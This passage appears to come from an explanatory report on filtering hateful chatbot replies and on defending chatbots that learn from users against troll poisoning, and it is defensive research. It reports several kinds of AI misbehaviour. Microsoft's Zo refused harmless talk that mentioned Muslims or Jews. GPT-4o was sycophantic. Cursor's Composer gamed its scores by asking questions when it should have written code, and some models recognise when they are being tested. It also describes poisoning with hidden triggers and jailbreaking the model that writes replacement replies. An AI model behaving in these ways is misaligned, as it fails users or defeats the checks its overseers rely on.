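If half of the replies were hateful, the same filter would have a precision of 99 percent. Researchers often test filters on collections in which a large share of the texts are hateful, so their precision figures don't apply to a working chatbot. In Becker and colleagues' test, where almost half of the texts were hateful, GPT-5-mini had a recall of 92 percent and a precision of 82 percent. It marked 748 of about 4,200 harmless texts as hateful, a false positive rate of about 18 percent. At that rate it would block nearly 1.8 million of the 10 million replies, but it would make far fewer mistakes on recipes and holiday plans than on the test texts, which were all about identity groups and many of which were full of profanity.

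A company can improve precision by sending only the blocked replies to a second, slower judge. If the judge performed as GPT-5-mini did in the test and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first filter, it would keep the block on about 8,700 of the 9,500 hateful replies and about 17,800 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About a third of the remaining blocks would be correct. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both tend to misclassify the same texts.

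### Moving the threshold

A company can make a classifier stricter or more lenient by moving its threshold. The recall and false positive rates in this table are invented, and the other figures come from applying those rates to the same 10 million replies.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Hateful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 100 | 499,500 | 1.9% |
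| Medium | 95% | 1% | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,990 | 41% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the software writes another reply after a block, a wrong block delays the user by a second or two, and a low threshold makes sense. If the user gets a refusal instead, half a million refusals a day would drive people away. For an account that posts in public, as Grok's does on X, one missed reply praising Hitler may do more damage than thousands of needless blocks.

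Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Becker and colleagues did this for nine hate speech detectors. Some detectors' F1 scores barely changed as the threshold moved, while Perspective's fell steeply on both sides of its best threshold. But thresholds that gave good overall scores worked badly for texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts and wrongly flagged 508, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The original study's results did not show this problem, so Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own thresholds. A company that checks only the overall score could introduce the same problem without noticing.

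### Hate without slurs

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested whether filters recognise hostility that sounds reasonable. They started with 4,745 hateful posts from social media and produced versions that led the reader to the same conclusion through talk of safety, values or tradition. On average, twelve models, including hate speech classifiers, general language models and guard models, recognised 77 percent of the original posts, 44 percent of the polite versions and 21 percent of the subtlest ones. GPT-5-mini's recognition rate fell from 92 percent on the original posts to 50 percent on the subtlest versions, and the rate for Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, fell from 71 percent to less than 1 percent.

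Some of the posts the filters missed may not have been hostile. Three annotators checked 500 cases, and by majority vote found a hostile position in 85 percent of the polite versions but only 64 percent of the subtlest versions. Still, the drop on the polite versions is too large for doubtful labels to explain. The main test also contained no harmless posts, so a model that called everything hateful would have scored 100 percent.

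Su and colleagues found that a small Qwen model recognised 23 percent of the subtlest posts, but 92 percent when they added the unstated premise, for example that the group harms the community. They conclude that such models can recognise hostility but often don't work out what a text implies. This is plausible, but such a premise is itself an open attack on the group, so adding it also makes the test much easier.

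The models did worst on posts about politics and social class, where hostility can resemble an ordinary argument about policy. Better models may not solve this, because people disagree about when an argument for less immigration becomes an attack on immigrants. A company that blocks more of these arguments will also block some that many of its users consider legitimate.

### Quoting hate in order to reject it

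A chatbot that debunks Holocaust denial has to say what the deniers claim, and a filter may mistake the debunking for denial. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes this error as confusing using hateful words with mentioning them, and reports that teaching systems the distinction helped. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found the same weakness. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. They missed hate that named no group, but flagged people arguing against hate and members of a group reclaiming a slur.

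Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both mistakes for five freely available systems. The harmless sentences in their test looked like hate because they quoted it, denied it, swore or mentioned a minority. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or profanity. These are the results for English:

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
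|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion weights | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion weights | 60.7% | 0.7% |

PolyGuard missed almost no hate, but it also flagged most of the harmless sentences. A different threshold would change this balance, so Sabadin and colleagues also compared the scores themselves. PolyGuard scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one 87 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for individual human annotators. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about two thirds of the sentences that argued against hate.

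The researchers point out that this test took the three guard models outside the task their developers built them for, which is checking requests to a chatbot for many kinds of danger. The test also presented each sentence alone, whereas a real filter may have the question that a reply answers. But the mistakes are relevant to chatbots that try to change people's minds. Claude reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories by discussing them in detail, and a filter that makes the same mistakes could block some of its best arguments.

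### What overblocking did to Zo

Microsoft released a chatbot called Zo on the messaging app Kik in December 2016, less than nine months after Tay. Zo refused to talk about politics, as TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016) reported. A Quartz journalist who chatted with Zo for more than a year found that it also shut down conversations that merely mentioned Jews, Arabs or Muslims. Zo replied sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes", but when the message was "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also brushed off a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted cheerfully about going to church.

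This filter screened users' messages rather than Zo's replies, but a filter on replies can cause the same harm if it blocks any answer that contains the word "Muslim". The people harmed by Microsoft's caution were largely members of the groups that trolls had got Tay to insult. A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that the company used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation". Zo's responses to a few terms became somewhat less abrupt after Quartz asked about them.

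Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid religion, but it still told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft said it had taken action to prevent such answers.

### Dialect, and words that change

Filters can also wrongly flag a dialect as abuse. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the problem came from the annotators who labelled the training examples. Sabadin and colleagues recount that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

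*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used classifier, Toxic-BERT, still scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These averages don't show how many texts a filter would block, which depends on the threshold. The reward models that companies use in preference training have a related bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that their accuracy in matching human preferences was about 4 percent lower on average for texts in African American Language.

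A chatbot that writes standard English will rarely trigger this bias with its own replies. The bias matters more if a company uses the same filter to clean users' messages before retraining, as Weeks and colleagues did in their experiment. The filter would then throw out more of what Black users wrote, so the chatbot would learn less from them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters have already removed a disproportionate share of African American Language from language models' training data.

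Hateful vocabulary also changes over time, so a filter can get worse without anyone altering it. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on older online comments and tested it on comments from 2017. Their measure of change in the language as a whole was only 0.08, well below the alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking a group had risen by about 3 percentage points, and the classifier was missing more toxic comments. Averages over all comments can hide a change like this because most comments are still about other things.

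Xin and colleagues then updated the classifier with 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. Recall on the 2017 comments rose from 85 to 88 percent. They also tested a classifier on DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to be hard for classifiers. The update raised recall there from 71 to 85 percent, while 800 randomly chosen examples raised it to 82 percent, so most of the improvement came from adding new examples rather than from how they were chosen.

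The updated classifier caught more of the hate in DynaHate partly by flagging more text overall, hateful or not. The published accuracy and recall imply that its false positive rate on that dataset rose from about 63 to 71 percent. On the 2017 comments, the rate stayed at about 21 percent. Regular updates can clearly help, but a company that tracks only recall could mistake a filter that flags more of everything for a better one.

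### Hate in other languages

In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 9 percent of the slur-free hate in English, but 63 percent in Arabic and 77 percent in Hindi written in Latin letters. Larger guard models separated hate from harmless text much better than the small one in nine of the eleven languages tested, but were hardly better than chance in Arabic and Hindi. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found a similar gap for African languages. Guard models reached F1 scores of up to 98.6 percent in English, but the researchers warn that such scores are a misleading guide to performance in languages with little training data.

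Chatbots can be less careful in languages other than English, so filters have more to catch in the languages where they are weakest. In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, putting each question to each chatbot ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that all four were less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. Asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said in English that there was no credible evidence and called the claim an echo of a conspiracy theory. In Persian it said he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". Gemini called the word "Jewlike" an antisemitic trope in English but usually treated the Persian equivalent as a matter for political analysis.

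ADL gives examples rather than rates, so the size of the gap between the English and Persian answers is unclear. ADL also reports 800 responses, although eight questions asked ten times of four chatbots in two languages make 640. Gemini translated the Persian answers and a native speaker checked only 20 of them, so some of the softer wording may come from the translation. ADL's explanation is still plausible. English has far more text that identifies and rejects antisemitism, and the Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult that writers seldom remark on. A filter trained on the same kind of text would probably miss that insult too.

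### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Many filters read one message or one reply at a time. *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines conversations in which harmless-looking sentences led chatbots to give toxic replies. Existing tools rated 82 percent of those sentences as safe. A filter on replies would have had a better chance of catching the problem, since the final replies were openly toxic.

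An output filter would be less likely to catch a chatbot that adopted a hateful idea over many turns, as Nomi sometimes did, if no single reply was toxic on its own. For example, the chatbot might say "Exactly, and nobody dares to admit it", which is harmless after a complaint about parking but harmful after a claim that women shouldn't vote.

A filter needs the earlier messages to tell these apart, but the added context can cause a new mistake. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 could read the user's question as well as the reply, and it learned to classify replies mostly by the question. Lenin and colleagues tested it with pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, and it got only 13.9 percent of the pairs right. Almost all of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first word, so training did little to make it use the rest of the reply. The developers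 then trained it on 106,000 more replies, many of them in pairs of this kind. This raised its average F1 score on six test collections from 72.8 to 83.6 percent and cut its false positives by 38 percent.

Reading whole conversations also takes more computing, and Sabadin and colleagues warn that it exposes more of people's private conversations to analysis. It would still miss a stereotype that appears only when many users' conversations are compared, like the one in GPT-4 Turbo's biographies.

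### How good are the best filters now?

HaloGuard 2.0 averaged 83.6 percent on English replies, level with the best Qwen3Guard models, although it has 0.8 billion weights and they have 4 and 8 billion. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, scored 70.5 percent on the same English collections, so developers have clearly made progress. A separate multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.1 percent on replies in 17 languages, against 78.1 percent for the best Qwen3Guard model.

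HaloGuard 2.0's error rates vary widely around the average. In a collection of replies to questions that only sound dangerous, it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the safe replies and missed 6 percent of the unsafe ones. It missed 30 percent of the unsafe replies in a second collection and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the safe ones in a third. These collections also cover subjects such as weapons, drugs and self-harm, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a filter recognises hate.

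The English result is probably somewhat inflated, because Lenin and colleagues used the filter's mistakes on the six test collections to decide what to train it on next, though they kept the test texts themselves out of the training data. *PGuard* (2026) reports a lower figure for multilingual replies, where the best model in its comparison, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 score of 79.3 percent. Guard models seem to do better with users' messages. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average of 88.7 percent for its best model on messages in several languages.

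No filter could score 100 percent on these tests, because some of the test labels are wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an earlier version and attributed 19 percent to wrong labels and 18 percent to disagreements about what the rules should forbid.

Filters also have less to catch if the chatbot rarely writes hateful text. Becker and colleagues made 1,836 attempts to get hateful text from each of nine chatbots, many with prompts meant to get past safety training. As judged by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, while a small Mistral model produced 1,253. For a company choosing between these models, that difference would matter far more than a few points in the filter's F1 score.

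### The filter doesn't change the chatbot

An output filter acts after the model has written its reply. Blocking a hateful reply doesn't change the weights or stored text that led to it, so the next user who asks a similar question may get another hateful reply. The filter also doesn't protect people who use the model through a service that lacks it.

Suppose the chatbot with 10 million replies a day drifts until 1 percent of them are hateful instead of 0.1 percent. With the same recall of 95 percent, the filter now misses 5,000 hateful replies a day instead of 500. The number of blocked replies rises from 109,400 to 194,000, so the company should notice that something has changed. But if the chatbot has drifted toward politely agreeing with conspiracy theories, the filter may catch few of the new replies, and the number of blocked replies may barely change.

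A blocked reply can also keep influencing the chatbot. Unless the software removes it from the context, the model will use it as input for the next reply and may continue in the same tone. The software might also save a note based on it, or the company might include it in the next round of training. To prevent this, the company has to delete the blocked reply everywhere, and it still has to find out why the chatbot wrote it.

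## How can a chatbot learn from users without learning from abusers?

An output filter does not remove the cause of a hateful reply. A company that wants its chatbot to keep learning from users therefore needs defences at every stage from choosing whose messages to keep to releasing the retrained model. It also needs separate defences for posts and notes that the chatbot reads but is not trained on. Much of the early work came from Meta, which expected trolls in BlenderBot 3's public demo and published methods for dealing with them the month the demo opened.

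### Judging users by all their messages

A single message often doesn't reveal whether its author is a troll. Someone who labels one insult as harmless may have misread it, but someone who does so eight times out of ten is probably trying to mislead the model. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether software can use this difference. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using about ten labelled messages from each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, most of whom gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

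Their most successful method worked like this:

1. Split the data into several parts and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Have the model predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen, and repeat this for every part.
3. Drop all the data from users who disagree with the predictions too often.
4. For everyone else, drop only the messages on which the user and the model disagree.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

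The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. A coin toss would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

| What the researchers removed | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who label everything safe | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 12% | 10% | 28% |
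| Exactly the trolls' bad data | 8% | 6% | 5% |

With no trolls, the method raised the error rate only from 4 to 5 percent. But against gaslight trolls, who send only subtle abuse and label all of it safe, it did worse than no defence. The helpers in this test sent no subtle abuse, so the model had no correctly labelled examples of it and probably learned to label it safe.

Dialogue-based learning has the same weakness, because users don't label their own messages and the software treats every message as a good example. For real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Ju and colleagues therefore used an existing safety classifier from earlier research, which had learned from other data. They scored each message with

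score = α · q + (1 − α) · Q

Here q is the classifier's safety score for the message, Q is the average score of the same user's other messages, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the classifier gives "Exactly, and nobody dares to admit it" a score of 0.6. The combined score is 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, and 0.4 if they average 0.2. A company that removes everything below 0.5 would keep the first user's message and remove the second's. On 527 real messages, this method identified troll-like messages more accurately than judging each message alone.

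### What Meta learned from real trolls

Xu and colleagues had far more data for BlenderBot 3x, with 353,000 conversations from the demo. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and about 30 percent of participants held such conversations. Paid raters found 23 percent of the users' messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8 percent in the others.

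The researchers first trained a small version of the chatbot on everything users had said, and the share of its replies that a reward model rated as good fell from 83 to 79 percent. When they instead used the reward model to sort the chatbot's own past replies, and trained the chatbot to repeat the good ones and avoid the bad ones, the share rose to 90 percent.

When the reward model was trained on 94,428 thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from the demo's users, its ratings matched those of careful human judges 80.7 percent of the time. Removing untrustworthy users raised this to 82 percent. Training on 22,928 ratings from paid raters instead gave 88.8 percent, and using both sources gave 89.2 percent. Removing untrustworthy users therefore helped much less than paying for a smaller number of trustworthy ratings.

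This training made the chatbot a better conversation partner but no safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64 to 60 percent. The researchers then took exchanges in which the chatbot had said something unsafe and replaced the unsafe reply with a polite suggestion to change the subject. They also trained the chatbot not to use such suggestions in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6 percent with no loss of quality. When they used a single stock sentence and left out the training on harmless conversations, the chatbot changed the subject so often that only 40 percent of its replies were rated good.

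The 99.6 percent is probably too high, because the classifier that judged the result also helped choose the training examples. For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, paid raters judged 94.4 percent of replies good, up from 85.3 percent, and 0.4 percent inappropriate, down from 1.3 percent. But those replies came from harmless conversations, so the improvement doesn't show how well the model would resist an attack.

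The number of trolls also depends on how a company presents its chatbot. Before the launch, Meta recruited some users through a small advertising campaign, and they were much less hostile than those who came after the press coverage.

### Limiting how much one account can teach

A company can also cap the number of messages it trains on from each account, without deciding who is an abuser. Suppose 10,000 ordinary users send 10 messages each and 20 abusers send 1,000 each. The abusers supply 20,000 of the 120,000 messages, or 16.7 percent. If the company caps each account at 10 messages, their share falls to 200 of 100,200, or 0.2 percent.

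The abusers can get around the cap by opening 2,000 accounts and sending 10 messages from each, which restores their share to 16.7 percent. How well a cap works therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account. Requiring a phone number for each account would make 2,000 accounts expensive, but it would also keep out people who want to stay anonymous.

A cap works better with a check on each user. Two thousand accounts that send only abuse are easy to recognise, so the attacker might send nine polite messages for every hostile one. The hostile share could then never exceed 10 percent, and reaching 5 percent would take 10,000 accounts.

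Caps do less against triggered attacks, in which the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. In the experiment with the invented wag, 100 hostile ratings had a clear effect. A cap of 10 ratings per account would only force that attacker to open 10 accounts instead of one. The cap also discards most of what the company's keenest honest users write. The company has to apply it before removing user identities for privacy, because it needs to know which messages came from the same account.

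### Learning only from messages that carry a lesson

Some training methods automatically reduce the influence of useless messages. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues published in March 2026 compares the probability the model assigns to its own reply before and after it sees the user's next message. If a user asks for an email and then asks "What is 27*4?", the second question doesn't change what a good email looks like, so the difference between the two probabilities is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. Even when the researchers trained the model on a random sample of chats, without selecting for feedback, it got slightly better at following instructions and only slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

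However, an abuser's message can be highly relevant. "Stop being so politically correct and answer properly" is a complaint about the last reply, much like a complaint that it was too long. The researchers acknowledge that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". The method also works quickly. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons. When the user began to prefer the opposite after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. A company could undo what an abuser taught the model just as quickly, but it would have to notice the problem first. The researchers suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback, though the result would then depend on how well the model applies them.

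Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide each message into parts before the model learns from it. If a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem, the correction changes the model's default behaviour. The request for an analogy goes to a second component, which controls when such a refinement is used, and the model learns nothing from the poem request. This could stop one user's taste for crude jokes from becoming the default for everyone. But the method sorts requests by whether they fit the task, and if the task is to write a speech about immigration, a request to make it more hostile may fit.

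Honest users can mislead a model too. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a small model do 30 shopping tasks a day for simulated users and train each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge read the users' reactions and counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. A later judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with that judge stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but then got worse because they had so few lessons.

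Across 97 two-week runs, models with more failures among their lessons ended up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In a customer-service test, users couldn't see whether the model had completed the task, and 80 percent of its lessons were failures that users had thanked it for. Users who thank a chatbot for confirming a conspiracy theory also can't tell that it has failed them.

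### Replacing the bad reply

Filtering the training data leaves a gap. If a company deletes every exchange in which someone answers an insult with another insult, the chatbot doesn't learn what to say to an insult, and any exchange that the filter missed becomes its only example. Optimus, the defence by Cheruvu and colleagues, fills the gap in much the same way as Meta's changes of subject:

1. A safety-trained language model reads each exchange and says whether it would be safe to continue. If it thinks not, Optimus treats the exchange as toxic.
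2. Another safety-trained model writes a kind, relevant reply to the same message, and this replaces the toxic one.
3. The company fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.
4. Preference training then makes the new reply more likely and the toxic one less likely.

The researchers tested Optimus against the 2023 attack in which hostile users disguise their messages to get past a filter. The table shows the percentage of messages to which the retrained DD-BART gave a toxic reply.

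| Defence | Ordinary messages | Toxic messages | Messages with the attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 54.8% | 62.2% |
| Filter before training and on replies | 1.7% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Optimus | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.04% |

Optimus also reduced less obvious harms, such as agreeing with a toxic remark. Filtering alone had left LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of harmful replies at 44 percent. Fine-tuning on the repaired data cut the rate to 8 percent, and preference training then cut it to 3 percent, below the 13 percent of a chatbot that nobody had attacked. With preference training but without the replacement replies in the fine-tuning data, the rate was 31 percent, so the replacements accounted for much of the reduction.

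The first step has to catch a fair amount, though not everything. In one test, the researchers weakened it until it recognised only 15 percent of the exchanges in which someone agrees with a toxic remark. After training, the chatbot still gave harmful replies to 46 percent of the test messages across all the less obvious harms, although the first step recognised the other kinds as well as before. An attacker can also target the model that writes the replacements. By adding text designed to break its safety training, the researchers got it to write toxic replacements about a tenth of the time, and the chatbot's final rate of harmful replies was 17 percent. Training took 2.5 hours with Optimus instead of 1.2, not counting the time to write the replacements.

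The judging program missed about 40 percent of the toxic examples in the researchers' check, so the true rates are probably all higher than the measured ones. This shouldn't much affect the comparison between defences unless Optimus fails to remove the kinds of toxicity that the program is worst at recognising.

### Testing each version before release

All of these defences let some abuse through, so the company also has to test the retrained model before anybody uses it. It can only do this if it updates the model in batches. Meta AI planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 this way rather than let it learn during conversations. But a chatbot updated in batches keeps its mistakes for longer.

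The simplest test puts the same set of messages to the old and the new version. Its sensitivity depends on which messages the company chooses. If the chatbot gives a bad reply with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the 2023 experiment, at an injection rate of 1 percent, DD-BART gave toxic replies to about 0.1 percent of ordinary messages and 9.6 percent of toxic ones. A tester who sent 1,000 ordinary messages would therefore have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one toxic reply, while a tester who sent 50 toxic messages would have a 99 percent chance. The uncorrupted DD-BART gave toxic replies to 0.6 percent of toxic messages, so one toxic reply in 50 would be weak evidence of corruption, but the corrupted version would give about five.

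A fixed test covers only the messages its designers thought of, and training may improve a model on exactly those. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader test. OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

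The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder. The new models also behaved more naturally than in ordinary tests, which they often identify as such. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations, but it identified some traditional tests almost every time.

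This method has two important gaps for a company worried about drift. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would almost certainly miss an attacker's secret trigger. It also replaces only one reply, so everything before that reply comes from the old model. If the new model tends to concede a little on every turn, the test won't include the conversation those concessions would have produced. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns, but that result was preliminary and covered its 20 kinds of behaviour in general.

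### Releasing slowly and going back

After testing, a company can give the new version to a small share of users and compare their conversations with everyone else's. This limits how many people see a fault, but the company still has to check for the fault to find it. OpenAI ran such a trial before the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025, and missed the model's flattery because it mostly measured users' ratings and usage. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the ratings are good.

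Some problems appear only in use. Cursor tests its Composer model before every release, but Jackson and colleagues describe how the model still learned to avoid bad scores for risky edits by asking the user questions instead of writing code. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often the model made edits. A chatbot company could similarly track how often its chatbot agrees with statements about particular groups, and investigate any sudden rise.

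The last resort is to bring back an older version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours with GPT-4o. This works well when a fault appears suddenly. If a model has drifted slowly, the company may not know which version was the last good one. With an update every five hours, a fault that takes a week to notice could have started in any of more than 30 versions. Going back also discards what honest users have taught the model since then, and it restores only the weights, θ. The hostile conversations remain in the training data, the bad version's notes remain in the memories the chatbot stores about users, and its public posts can still turn up in searches.

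### Text that the chatbot reads but doesn't train on

The company can tell the model the source of each piece of text in the context, C, or an outside store, M. BlenderBot 3 did this in a simple way by putting special markers in front of search results and stored notes. The company can also instruct the model to treat marked text as something a stranger wrote, which it may report but shouldn't obey or imitate. xAI did roughly the opposite in July 2025, when it instructed Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering.

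Marking posts as untrusted should help most against those that contain commands, such as a profile that tells Grok to use a slur. It will probably do less against the general influence of a long hostile thread, because the model still computes its reply from every word it reads. Grok 4, for example, changed some of its political answers after reading books that contained no commands. But if the model ignores posts too thoroughly, it can't tell users what people are saying, which is the reason for searching posts.

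The main control on memory is letting users see and delete what the chatbot has stored. In an example from Meta AI, BlenderBot 3 shortens a user's statement, "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", to the note "I have a black cat". Such shortening can drop the chatbot's objections. If a user claims that a hidden group runs the banks, a safer note would record that the user believes this and that the chatbot disagreed.

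Being able to inspect memory helps users who don't want a biased chatbot. A user who believes in the hidden group will read the note, find it correct and keep it. Starting a new chat clears C, and turning memory off keeps M out as well, but the user then has to explain an allergy or a job again. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. A company could therefore leave memory on and keep stored opinions out of conversations about politics, religion and ethnic groups, while still using stored facts such as the allergy.

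### Who decides which users are abusers?

Several of these defences require someone to decide which users the chatbot shouldn't learn from. Ju and colleagues' method excludes people who often disagree with a model trained on everybody's labels, so it can exclude an honest minority along with the trolls. Against ordinary trolls, only 54 percent of the examples it removed were actually bad. Xu and colleagues called their cutoff for excluding users, 5 percent of messages flagged, "relatively arbitrary". With a classifier biased against African American English, the same cutoff would exclude more Black users who had done nothing wrong.

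This problem is worse because abusers are rare. Suppose a test catches 19 of the 20 abusers in the example with the cap, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 10,000 ordinary users. The company then excludes 200 ordinary users, more than ten for every abuser it catches. These will mostly be people with unusual opinions, dialects or senses of humour, so the chatbot will learn less about them, whereas excluding 200 ordinary users at random would hardly change it.

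People who behave badly can still give useful feedback. In the adversarial conversations with BlenderBot 3, paid raters judged 81 percent of the replies that users had liked to be good. The likes added little information, because the raters also judged 77 percent of the replies that users hadn't rated to be good. Complaints were more informative, since only 36 percent of the replies that these users marked as off-topic were good. A company that excluded all these users would lose some accurate criticism.

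One answer is that the company should decide what the chatbot learns from users. OpenAI took this view after the GPT-4o update, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This makes it clear whom to blame, but it also lets an owner build personal politics into a chatbot, as critics accuse Musk of doing with Grok. Ju and colleagues mention another possibility, letting trusted users judge the others, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandals. But volunteers have biases too, and would have to read other people's private chats.

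A third answer is to give each user a separate model or memory. OpenAI has acknowledged that a single default can't suit 500 million people. Nobody's opinions would affect anyone else's chatbot, so the company wouldn't need to exclude anyone. But a user who hates migrants would get a chatbot that agrees, which might strengthen the hatred.

The company could exclude people for conduct, such as using slurs or running hundreds of accounts, but not for opinions, such as wanting less immigration. That is easier to defend in public, but it lets in polite abusers. Optimus keeps a hostile user's message and replaces only the answer, so a company using this method wouldn't have to judge the user. It would still have to decide what a good answer to "don't you think there are just too many of them?" is, and people who disagree about immigration will disagree about that too.
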